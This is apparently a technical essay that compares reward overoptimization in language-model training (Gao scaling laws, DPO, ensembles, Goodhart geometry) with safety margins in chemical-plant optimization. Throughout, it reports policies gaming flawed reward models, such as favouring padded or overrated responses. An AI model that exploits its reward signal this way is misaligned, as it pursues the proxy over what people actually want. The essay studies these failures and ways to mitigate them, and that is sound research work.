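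The split between α and β is a reasonable interpretation, but the experiment didn't test it. Long-tailed noise could produce part of the β term. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that regressional Goodhart would look the same in these curves as causal Goodhart, in which the proxy rewards a feature that accompanies quality without causing it.

### How far to optimize with M comparisons

In the 2022 experiment, more comparisons gave better gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training for four passes over 2,000 did not. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

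*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a scaling law from a simple model. Each possible response has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a fraction p of all responses is relevant, and the policy chooses among these using M comparisons. Two things limit how much it can gain over a reference policy that has no information about rewards.

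One is how far the policy may move. If it stays within K nats of the reference policy, its gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive number t. The tightest of these bounds, at t = √(2K)/σ, is σ√(2K). The other limit is the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and nothing is known about the rest. The policy can do no better than choose the best response among those 2pM, and the highest of m normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log m) on average. Together, with a small adjustment for prompts that have no relevant response, the limits give

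gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The same mathematics underlies the optimizer's curse, where the highest of many estimates also grows very slowly with their number, but here the growth is in real reward rather than forecast error. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that achieve a gain within a constant factor of the bound, so the best possible gain in this model scales as the square root of min(log M, K).

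It follows that K should grow in proportion to log(pM). A smaller K leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one moves the policy further without any prospect of more reward. With ten times as many comparisons, K should rise by only 2.3 nats. For best-of-n, where the divergence is close to log n − 1, the number of samples should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. The rule doesn't give a numerical limit, because nobody knows p, which represents how well comparisons from one prompt carry over to another. With 300,000 comparisons, log(pM) is 12.6 if p is 1 and 8.0 if p is 0.01.

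The theory predicts a plateau beyond this point rather than a decline. The proxy in the proof is the expected true reward given the data, and maximizing that can't lower the true reward on average. A trained reward model doesn't come with this guarantee, so the decline that Gao and colleagues measured has a cause that the theory doesn't include.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, they sampled 600 responses and formed 300 pairs. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached.

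For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explains 99.2 percent of the variation in that peak reward, compared with 99.0 percent for log M, 80.3 for √M and 57.1 for M. The poor fits for √M and M are good evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, but √(log M) and log M fit almost equally well, so the exact form remains uncertain. √(log M) has a clearer advantage for the two larger proxies. When the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels, its fit fell to between 94.7 and 96.3 percent, and log M fit slightly better for the smallest proxy. The range of 97 to 99 percent in the paper's abstract applies only to labels without noise.

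The experiment supports the law better than it supports the stopping rule. The researchers found each peak by looking at the gold reward, which a developer can't do, and they fitted the peak's height rather than its position. They also increased M by adding prompts, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more varied ones. And they didn't train a policy. Their second method, exponential tilting, only reweights the 8,192 responses that the reference policy had written, whereas reinforcement learning can move toward responses that policy would almost never write.

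### Methods without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from a known result: if a policy maximizes a reward r(y) minus τ times its KL divergence from the reference policy, the best policy is

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

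r(y) = τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Z.

A comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the term with Z cancels. Developers can therefore put the logarithms of the policy's probability ratios into the loss that would normally train a reward model, and adjust the policy until it predicts people's choices. The policy then serves as its own reward model and may have a reward model's errors.

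In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, show the same rise and fall. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and asked GPT-4 whether each summary was better than the one in the dataset. With a weak penalty, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest, when trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fits these win rates well, but so does a quadratic in d, which they use for best-of-n, so the data don't favor either form.

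Rafailov and colleagues explain overoptimization here by how little the loss determines, since the usual explanation, that the policy searches for responses a separate network overrates, doesn't apply directly. Suppose there are three possible responses, the reference policy gives the first two equal probability, and the data contain one comparison in which the first wins and one in which the second wins. The loss depends only on the ratio of the first two probabilities, and it is lowest when they are equal. A policy that gives them 50 percent each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 0.05 percent each and puts the remaining 99.9 percent on the third response, which nobody has judged. Real datasets contain only a tiny fraction of all possible responses, so there are many unjudged responses to which a policy could shift probability in this way. The least-squares fit in the reactor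 had a similar weakness, since it matched the measurements at one operating point but did not determine the slope of the error.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the summarization test with a gold reward model and a newer 3-billion-parameter policy, and included methods designed to prevent overoptimization. With a weak penalty, all the earlier methods except χPO, a variant of DPO with a stronger penalty, still overoptimized. They typically peaked after 30 to 40 percent of the data.

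They trace the failure to the penalty built into the DPO loss. Near the reference policy, the loss contains a term that averages the squared difference in log ratios over the training pairs. This term pulls the policy back in the same direction as a real KL penalty only if the pairs come from the current policy. The pairs come from the reference policy, so the pull weakens or changes direction as training moves the current policy away. In a calculation with four possible responses, the term and a real KL penalty pulled in nearly the same direction when the penalty was strong, but could pull in opposite directions when it was weak. Nguyen and colleagues correct for this by weighting each pair by how likely the current policy is to write it. In their experiments, this nearly stopped the updates at a d of about 5.5 and prevented the decline.

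Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, describe over-optimization as a problem of data coverage. DPO has a guarantee only if the data cover the responses of every policy that training might produce. A method that discounts responses that the data support poorly needs data covering only one good policy to do about as well as that policy. Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for a version of DPO that trains several policies on separate parts of the data and favors responses on which they agree, though the proof assumes a finite list of prompts and responses.

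They also warn against using the loss on held-out comparisons to decide when to stop training, because it is only loosely related to the quality of what the model writes. Similarly, Rafailov and colleagues found that for DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the policy's accuracy in predicting preferences had much relation to its win rate. A developer who leaves out the reward model therefore still needs new judgments of the policy's own responses.

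### Comparison with the reactor

The two-step method produced the same pattern in the Williams-Otto reactor, where refitting moved the plant from its true optimum to a point with higher forecast profit but lower actual profit.

The errors are in different places, however. The reactor's profit formula was correct because the engineers knew the prices, but the plant model mispredicted how much product each setting would yield. A language model's output is known exactly, and the error is in the reward model's score. Only another judgment of the output's quality can help, because measuring the output more carefully would reveal nothing new.

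The errors also grow differently. Each new fit of the reactor model uses measurements from the plant's current settings, but in the experiments above, the comparisons stay fixed while the policy moves away from them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes how strong optimization takes the policy to outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. The βd² term has no upper limit, and the proxy reward doesn't indicate when to stop optimizing. Collecting new comparisons from the current policy would keep the data current, and Gao and colleagues use their curve to estimate how much that could help.

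### The gold model is not a person

All the gold rewards in these experiments come from neural networks, so the experiments leave out cases where human labels miss what people want, as with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball. Gao and colleagues' gold and proxy models also shared an architecture, and the gold labels were perfectly consistent, unlike human judgments. If both models overrate the same kind of response, the gold score keeps rising after human ratings would have started to fall, so the real decline could begin earlier than measured. Aouad and colleagues took their gold model and proxies from different model families, which should reduce this problem, but they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

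The riddle shows how a gold model can be wrong. Of 30,000 samples, the proxy gave its highest score to one saying that a pothole is "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity". The gold model scored this 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave "A sponge". The additional search had therefore improved the answer by the experiment's measure, though most people who know the riddle would prefer "A sponge".

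Different substitutes for human judgment can also rank training methods differently. Nguyen and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with a version that penalizes length, using a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured how often a judge rated each policy's responses above the dataset's preferred ones. The length penalty raised that rate from 81.8 to 83.9 percent when the judge was a trained reward model, but lowered it from 71.1 to 58.0 percent when the judge was GPT-4.

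## How a wrong objective does its damage at the constraint boundary

Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline in gold reward to proxies that become less reliable as the policy moves away from the data. But a proxy that is equally wrong everywhere can also cause a decline. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) traces this second kind of decline to the limits on what a policy can do. The paper treats reinforcement learning as a linear program. Many plant planning models are also linear programs, so this theory is probably the closest mathematical link between the two fields.

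### Policies as points in a polytope

The theory concerns a Markov decision process. An agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on s and a. A discount factor γ, below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The occupancy measure of a policy π records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted in the same way:

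η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

With γ = 0.9, the entries add up to 10. If there is one state and two actions, an agent that always takes the first action has the measure (10, 0), and one that tosses a coin has (5, 5). The policy's expected total reward is

J(π) = Σ η(s, a) R(s, a),

which is linear in η.

Not every list of numbers is an occupancy measure. Visits to a state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from all states, so for each state s′

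Σₐ η(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ τ(s, a, s′) η(s, a),

where μ is the starting probability, τ is the transition probability and the last sum runs over all states and actions. No entry can be negative. These equations work like the material balances around a tank, and any list that satisfies them belongs to some policy. Because they are linear, any mixture of two achievable measures is also achievable, which makes the set convex. Its sides are flat, so it is a polytope, and its corners come from policies that never randomize. With two states and two actions, η has four entries, but the two balances leave a two-dimensional region with at most four corners. For a chatbot answering a single prompt, the measure is just the list of response probabilities, and each corner is a policy that always gives the same response.

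Finding the best policy therefore means maximizing a linear function over a polytope. This is a linear program, and at least one corner of the polytope is always optimal. Many plant planning models have the same form, with quantities of feed and product as the variables, prices in the objective, and material balances and equipment capacities as the constraints. Others are more complicated, such as the one described in *Reinforcement Learning-Driven Plant-Wide Refinery Planning Using Model Decomposition* (2025), which has whole-number decisions and nonlinear terms for product properties.

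### Climbing the wrong objective

Suppose a plant makes x tons of one product and y tons of another. Furnace capacity requires 3x + y ≤ 30, separation capacity requires x + 2y ≤ 20, and neither quantity can be negative. The feasible region has corners at (0, 0), (10, 0), (8, 6) and (0, 10). True profit is 2x + 3y, but the optimizer uses 2x + 0.6y, which badly understates the profit from the second product.

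An optimizer that starts at the origin and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest goes through these points:

| Point | Proxy | True profit |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the start | 0 | 0 |
| (9.09, 2.73), where it reaches the furnace limit | 19.8 | 26.4 |
| (10, 0), where it stops | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| (8, 6), the true optimum, which it never visits | 19.6 | 34.0 |

At first, the proxy and the true profit both rise, because the two objectives point in directions 39.6 degrees apart, which is less than 90. At the furnace limit, the optimizer can no longer move in the proxy's direction, so it moves along the edge toward (10, 0), which still raises the proxy slightly. Each unit of distance along the edge adds 0.06 to the proxy and subtracts 2.2 from the true profit.

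The proxy's error, 2.4y too little, follows the same formula throughout the region, so the proxy didn't become less accurate along the way. The limit blocked movement in the direction in which the two objectives mostly agreed and left one in which they disagreed. Karwowski and colleagues show that true reward can fall at a boundary only if the angle between proxy and true reward is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to that boundary. Here the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular is only 1.7 degrees. This angle shrinks or stays the same as the optimizer meets more boundaries, so a fall becomes more likely the longer optimization continues.

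An error in the proxy leaves the chosen plan unchanged until it passes a threshold, and then the plan jumps to another corner. If the proxy is 2x + cy, the corner (10, 0) scores 20 and the corner (8, 6) scores 16 + 6c, so the optimizer switches from (10, 0) to (8, 6) when c passes two thirds. It switches again, to (0, 10), when c passes 4. The true value of c is 3, but a planner who used 0.7 would still choose the best plan. With c at 0.66, the plan loses 14 of a possible 34. At exactly two thirds, every point on the edge between the first two corners scores the same. In general, the best points for a linear reward always form a face of the polytope, which may be a single corner or something larger, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proves this for occupancy measures.

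This geometry can explain a drop on one task, but probably not the average decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Well-behaved independent errors can't produce that decline.

### How often the true reward falls

To see how common such drops are, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small environments: square grids with sides of 2 to 14 cells, grids with a cliff the agent could slip over, trees, and random environments with up to 512 states. In each, they drew two reward functions at random, treated the first as the true reward, and made a series of proxies by blending in more and more of the second. They then optimized each proxy with increasing strength, using two methods that start from random behavior and gradually make it more purposeful.

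The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the resulting 30,400 data points. The researchers rescaled each reward so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. They measured severity mainly by the normalized drop height, which is the highest true reward reached during optimization minus the true reward at the end. The plant example has a drop height of 0.19, since profit peaks at 26.4 and ends at 20 on a scale from 0 to 34. In the experiment, small drops were much more common than large ones.

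Proxies at a wider angle to the true reward produced larger drops (a correlation of 0.29), and the drops began earlier. Agents that discounted the future heavily had slightly smaller drops. The number of states made no significant difference, at least up to the sizes tested. The 19.3 percent figure depends on how the researchers sampled the rewards, and designers don't choose proxies at random. It is therefore better evidence that drops can occur without special circumstances than an estimate of how often they occur in real projects.

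### A stopping rule based on angles

In the plant example, the damage began when the proxy started to rise much more slowly. Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. Let φ be the angle between the optimizer's next step and the proxy's own direction. The proxy's gain per unit of distance is then ‖R‖ cos φ, where ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, counting only directions within the polytope. If the true reward is at most θ degrees from the proxy, the step is at most φ + θ degrees from the true reward. The step can lower the true reward only if that sum exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. So the optimizer should stop as soon as

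(gain in proxy) / (distance moved) < ‖R‖ sin θ.

(The paper's pseudocode prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the corollary it implements has it right.)

In the plant, ‖R‖ is 2.09 and θ is 39.6 degrees, so the threshold is 1.33. The proxy gains 2.09 per unit of distance on the first stretch and 0.06 on the second. The optimizer therefore stops at the furnace limit with a profit of 26.4, which is better than 20 but well short of 34.

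The rule guarantees that the true reward never falls during optimization, provided that θ is an upper bound on the angle. If the proxy's gain per unit of distance also never increases along the path, as with steepest ascent, the stopping point has the highest worst-case true reward of any point on the path. The worst case is taken over all true rewards of a given size within an angle θ of the proxy.

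Guarding against all those possibilities sacrifices profit. Suppose the planner prices the second product at 1 instead of 0.6. Unrestricted optimization would now reach the furnace limit at (8.57, 4.29) and move along it to the true optimum at (8, 6). The rule still stops it at (8.57, 4.29), with a profit of 30 instead of 34, because profit would have fallen along that edge under some other true objective at the same angle from the proxy.

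In the experiments, the early-stopping rule prevented every drop, but the average loss of true reward ranged from 10 percent in the random environments to 44 percent in the cliff grids. Among the runs in which unrestricted optimization caused a drop, a fitted line shows the loss from stopping falling from 39 percent for the smallest drops to zero at a drop height of about 0.21. The line fits loosely, but it suggests that stopping early increased true reward on average only when the drop it prevented was larger than that. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a drop is essential.

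The rule also needs a bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which nobody has for a language model. If the assumed bound is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. With a bound of 1 degree, for example, the plant optimizer would move all the way to (10, 0). A bound that is too large is safe but gives up more reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from expert judgments of the true reward. They also describe a version that gets a better proxy whenever the rule would stop it, and prove that this version reaches the true optimum if the successive proxies approach the true reward. A KL penalty also acts much like early stopping, but it depends on how far the policy has moved, whereas this rule depends on how little the latest move gained.

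*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) replaces the angle with the more easily estimated correlation r between proxy and true reward over the situations a reference policy encounters. Liu and colleagues look for the policy with the best worst case over all true rewards with that correlation. Their objective is the proxy reward minus a penalty with weight √(1 − r²)/r. Writing r as cos θ turns this weight into tan θ, the same factor that appears when Karwowski and colleagues search all policies for the best worst case instead of stopping along one path. Both penalties apply to the part of a policy's movement that does not raise the proxy reward. In five test environments, Liu and colleagues got better worst-case rewards than an earlier method that only penalized distance from the reference policy. Their guarantee excludes policies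 that do things the reference policy never does, because a correlation measured on the reference policy's behavior implies nothing about the reward for other behavior.

Liu and colleagues also use a narrower definition of reward hacking, from Laidlaw and colleagues, under which it occurs only if the optimized policy ends up worse than the reference policy. Under this definition, the fall from 26.4 to 20 isn't reward hacking if the plant started at the origin, where profit was zero, but it is if the plant was already running at (6, 5), which is worth 27, because climbing the proxy from there leads to the same bad corner. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses this definition and proves that its method of correcting a proxy avoids such outcomes. The comparison with the starting policy matters more for a chatbot that is already useful before reward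 training than for an agent that starts out acting at random.

### Wrong limits instead of wrong prices

So far we have assumed that the optimizer knows the feasible region exactly but has the wrong objective. In a plant, the constraints are often less certain than the objective, because prices come from contracts while limits depend on a process model. For example, *Two-stage Residual Learning for Modelling Strength-Informed Optimisation of Thermal Systems* (Ansar et al., 2026) optimizes a refinery under a ceiling on carbon dioxide emissions. The ceiling applies to predicted emissions, so if the model underpredicts them, the plant can exceed the ceiling even when the optimizer's solution satisfies it.

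The two kinds of error have quite different effects on the two-product plant:

| Optimizer's error | Plan chosen | True profit | Furnace load (limit 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (8, 6) | 34.0 | 30 |
| Second product priced at 1, not 3 | (8, 6) | 34.0 | 30 |
| Second product priced at 0.6, not 3 | (10, 0) | 20.0 | 30 |
| Furnace limit taken as 33 | (9.2, 5.4) | 34.6 | 33 |
| Furnace limit taken as 27 | (6.8, 6.6) | 33.4 | 27 |

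A price error has no effect until it moves the optimizer to another corner. It then costs a lot of money, but no plan in those rows breaks a limit. An error in the furnace limit moves the corner itself, and, as with the 250-degree furnace wall, any optimistic error leads to a violation that barely shows in the profit figures. The stopping rule doesn't prevent this because θ is zero when the prices are right, and the rule then lets the optimizer continue to the corner of the wrong region.

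In reinforcement learning, the feasible region is a polytope of occupancy measures, whose balance equations contain the transition probabilities. An agent that plans with a mistaken model of these probabilities therefore optimizes over the wrong polytope. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies this case and calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. Unless the model and the real environment rank all policies identically, or one of them rates every policy the same, such a pair exists in any policy set that allows small continuous changes, even if the set contains only nearly optimal policies.

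The paper also proves that errors about the environment can be recast as errors about the reward, but not always the reverse. If a wrong model reverses the order of two policies, some wrong reward function produces the same reversal in the true environment. The proof constructs this reward from the difference between the two policies' occupancy measures, so it reproduces that mistake but not necessarily the model's others. The reverse fails, for example, when rewards depend only on the action, because a wrong reward can then favor the wrong action but no error about what happens next can.

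For a designer who can tolerate small reversals, the paper calculates how far ahead an agent can safely plan. With rewards between 0 and 1, let δ be the largest error in the model's transition probabilities, measured as total variation distance, and let ε be the largest reversal the designer will accept. The horizon 1/(1 − γ) is safe if it is no more than

H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

If the model's error is 1 percent and the tolerance is 1, the most a single step can earn, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending that horizon to 101 steps requires a model 100 times as accurate.

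Even so, a wrong transition model differs from a wrong furnace limit, because a plant can run above its furnace limit but an agent can't violate the true balance equations, which describe what actually happens. If the agent's model is wrong, it gets different visit frequencies, and a different reward, from those it planned.

### Turning a limit into a penalty

One way to bring limits into the theory is to move them into the objective. For a limit g(x) ≤ 0, the optimizer maximizes f − λg, where the weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of g. If the model has errors e in the objective and e_g in the constraint, it actually maximizes

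f̂ − λĝ = (f − λg) + (e − λe_g),

so the constraint error is now part of the objective error. The theory of wrong objectives then applies to it, but the limit loses much of its force.

In the two-product plant, replacing the furnace limit with a penalty gives the objective 2x + 3y − λ(3x + y − 30). For a fixed λ, the 30 only adds a constant, so the optimizer picks the same plan whether the limit is 30 or 33. With λ at 0.19, it picks (20, 0), which loads the furnace to twice its limit. At 0.21, it picks (0, 10), which uses a third of the furnace's capacity and earns 30. At exactly 0.2, the right plan, (8, 6), ties with every other point on the separation limit from (0, 10) to (20, 0).

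Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues show in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms and otherwise as much time as possible in a hallway between them. Choosing at random between the two moves available at each step solves the problem, but no fixed weights on the two rooms lead an optimizer to that policy. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time in the hallway and neglects at least one room. If one room's weight is above 1 and higher than the other's, the agent stays in that room permanently. If both weights are 1, every policy scores the same.

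Their remedy is to keep adjusting the weights while the agent operates, raising a room's weight when the agent has neglected it. The agent then switches between policies that each break the requirements but together satisfy them on average over time. That is good enough for patrolling rooms, but not for a furnace wall with a 250-degree limit, because a wall that alternated between 240 and 260 degrees would meet the limit on average and still overheat half the time.

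A penalty that applies only above the limit does better. In the plant, charging λ for each unit of furnace load over 30 makes (8, 6) the best plan as long as λ is more than 0.2. If λ is 1 and the optimizer's limit is wrongly set at 33, it chooses (9.2, 5.4). It calculates that plan's value as 34.6, but the plan is worth 31.6 after the charge for exceeding the true limit of 30. The constraint error has become an overestimate of 3, and the loss of 2.4 relative to (8, 6) is within the bound set by the difference in errors. But the figure of 2.4 depends on someone's decision to charge 1 per unit of overload. If λ were 0.1, the optimizer would run the furnace at 60, because the extra profit would exceed the charge.

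An infinite penalty would make the constraint absolute again. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes earlier work that sets the reward to minus infinity once an agent has violated a constraint, but it uses a bounded penalty itself because its performance guarantees depend on bounded values. A large enough error in the estimated reward can outweigh a bounded penalty. Reward training has the same weakness, since a forbidden response can still score highest if the reward model overrates its other features by enough.

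Conversely, designers can add a constraint to make up for a flawed objective. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) builds an environment with a known gap between proxy and true reward to measure how well this works. In the two-product plant, a manager who suspects that the proxy undervalues the second product could require at least 6 tons of it. The optimizer would then choose (8, 6) even with the price at 0.6. The minimum doesn't have to be exact, since requiring 5 tons gives a profit of 31.7 and requiring 7 gives 33.

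## Safety margins: back-off from constraints and pessimistic rewards

A plant whose average sits exactly on a limit will break that limit about half the time, since disturbances push it above the average about as often as below. Engineers therefore use back-off, giving the optimizer a stricter limit than the real one. Some AI researchers similarly lower a response's score when the reward model may have overrated it. Both methods give up some performance for safety. The hard part is choosing the size of the margin, and engineers usually have better information for this than AI developers do.

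### From a probability to a margin

For a limit g(x) ≤ 0, the optimizer instead enforces

g(x) + b ≤ 0,

where b is the back-off. For the furnace wall, g is the temperature minus 250, so a back-off of 5 makes the optimizer plan for 245 degrees. To choose b, engineers first decide how often they can accept a violation. They write this as a chance constraint,

P(g(x) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the accepted probability of a violation, for example 0.05.

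Suppose the wall temperature varies around its predicted value with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. If the variation is Gaussian, 95 percent of readings are less than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so b is 1.645 × 3, or about 4.9 degrees. The furnace's wall temperature is 150 + u at throughput u, so the furnace runs at a throughput of 95.1 instead of 100 and loses 4.9 percent of its profit.

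Engineers who know the standard deviation but not the shape of the distribution can use Cantelli's inequality. It holds for any distribution with a finite variance, and puts the chance of exceeding the mean by k standard deviations or more at no more than 1/(1 + k²). This equals 0.05 when k is √19, or 4.36, which gives a margin of 13.1 degrees. The margin is so large because it has to cover cases like an occasional burner fault, where the wall is 0.7 degrees below its mean 95 percent of the time and 13.1 degrees above it the rest of the time. The gap between the two margins widens as the wanted probability rises:

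| Wanted probability | Margin for Gaussian errors | Margin for any distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.9 | 13.1 |
| 99% | 7.0 | 29.8 |
| 99.9% | 9.3 | 94.8 |

The last margin would leave the furnace with 5 percent of its throughput. Simulation usually gives a less wasteful answer, in four steps:

1. Optimize the plant's operation with some starting value of b.
2. Simulate many runs, drawing the disturbances and uncertain parameters at random.
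3. Count the runs that break the real limit.
4. Raise b if the share is above α, lower it if the share is well below α, and start again.

The optimization has to be repeated for each new margin because changing the margin changes how the plant operates, which can change how much the plant varies. The simulations also give only an estimate of how often the limit is violated. Two violations in 1,000 simulations are few enough to claim with 99 percent confidence that the limit holds at least 99 percent of the time, but with three, the confidence falls just below 99 percent.

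A batch process has to stay within its limits from start to finish. If a limit holds with 95 percent probability at each of 12 independent checks, it holds at all 12 only 54 percent of the time. A joint chance constraint therefore caps the probability that a run breaks any limit at any time.

The count includes only the variation that someone put into the simulation. If the model gives the furnace a slope of 0.95 when the true slope is 1, an optimizer with a margin of 4.9 degrees chooses a throughput of 100.1. The wall temperature then averages 250.1 degrees, and the wall overheats about half the time. A simulation with the same wrong slope would show overheating only 5 percent of the time, though a thermometer on the wall would soon reveal the error.

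### Margins for a learned controller

In *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020), Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues used this procedure to train a reinforcement-learning policy for a simulated bioreactor in which cyanobacteria make phycocyanin, a natural colorant. The policy sets the light intensity and the nitrate inflow, and its reward is mainly the product concentration at the end of the batch. Throughout the batch, the nitrate concentration must not exceed 800, nor the ratio of product to biomass 0.011.

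They first trained a policy without margins and simulated it. For each limit and time step, they set a starting margin equal to the gap between the average of g and a high quantile of g. They then multiplied the margins for each limit by a factor, retrained the policy and counted violations in new simulations. A search algorithm chose the next factors to try and needed at most 13 rounds. They aimed for the smallest margins at which the lower confidence bound on the probability of satisfying both limits reached the target level.

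In the first test, the reactor's equations were known, but three parameters were uncertain by 10 percent. In the second, the model was a Gaussian process fitted only to data from eight simulated batches. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that estimates the error of each prediction it makes.

| | Known equations | Model fitted to data |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted probability of satisfying both limits | 99% | 95% |
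| Share of runs within limits, no margin | 51% | 24% |
| Share of runs within limits, with margin | 100% | 97% |
| Final product, no margin | 0.167 | 0.171 |
| Final product, with margin | 0.163 | 0.153 |

The margins lowered the product concentration by 2.4 percent in the first test and 10.5 percent in the second. The paper doesn't convert these figures into profit. They overstate the loss, because the policy without margins got some of its extra product by breaking the limits.

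In *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021) point out that earlier methods of this kind ignored differences between the training model and the real process. They trained a policy on a Gaussian process fitted to 32 simulated batches of microalgae producing lutein, then tested it on the equations that had generated the data, which stood in for the plant. Their margins depend on the model's own error estimates, and the reward penalizes entering regions where the model is uncertain.

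The policy stayed within all three limits in each of 500 test runs. A conventional optimizer that used the plant's equations but ignored the variation in their parameters did so in only 5 to 7 percent of runs. The policy with margins scored about 8 percent lower on the process objective, which mainly rewards lutein. A controller that re-optimized at every step also used the equations but ignored the variation. It stayed within the limits in 15 percent of runs and scored lower than the policy with margins, because it often couldn't find a feasible plan once the process drifted close to a limit.

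Mowbray and colleagues aimed for a 99.9 percent probability of staying within the limits. Five hundred runs without a violation support a claim of only about 99.4 percent at 95 percent confidence. Supporting 99.9 percent would take about 3,000 runs without a violation. They also warn that the policy would probably do worse from starting conditions that its training didn't cover. Both studies are simulations, so neither shows how well such margins would hold in a working plant.

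### Lowering uncertain rewards

The usual way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty is to train several reward models and see how much they disagree. Together, the models form an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores R₁ to R_k that its members give a response:

- the mean of the scores;
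- the lowest score, min Rᵢ;
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The second and third rules are pessimistic, since they assume that a disputed response is worse than its average score suggests. Suppose three reward models score three responses, and λ is 0.1:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Mean − 0.1 × variance | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
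| First | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 9, 5, 1 | 5 | 3.9 | 1 |
| Third | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

With only the first two responses, the mean selects the second and both pessimistic rules select the first. If the second response's 9 came from one model's mistake, pessimism kept the policy from exploiting it. But suppose the third response is padded and deserves a 2, and all three models have learned to reward padding. Their scores agree, so neither pessimistic rule lowers its score, and all three rules select it.

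The penalty resembles back-off, but it applies to the objective, where subtracting the same amount from every response's reward doesn't change which one is chosen. The penalty therefore has to vary between responses, and it makes the choice worse if it is larger for good responses than for bad ones.

### The ensemble experiments of 2023

Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' set-up, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplying the gold scores. Each ensemble had five proxies that started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same comparisons. They differed only in the random starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data. The researchers also ran a version with a quarter of the labels reversed, because people often disagree about which response is better.

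In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples per prompt, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30 percent higher than the average for single reward models, and up to about 75 percent higher with the noisy labels. Overoptimization did not occur with either pessimistic rule, but it did occur with the ensemble mean when the labels were noisy.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent it, which reduced performance considerably. Ensembles of three reward models did noticeably worse than ensembles of four, but adding a fifth model helped little.

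In the same experiment, with noisy labels, the variance between members' scores grew about 2.5 times during training on the mean score, but only about 20 percent during training with the variance penalty. Optimizing the mean had moved the policy toward responses that some members scored too high, much as the furnace optimizer favored furnaces with optimistic slopes.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it. Some kinds of hacking persisted because all the members made similar errors, as with the third response in the example. Ensembles whose members had been pretrained separately generalized better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, the kind that Coste and colleagues used. Separate pretraining makes the members' errors less similar, but it takes far more compute, and the members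 still learn from the same human judgments.

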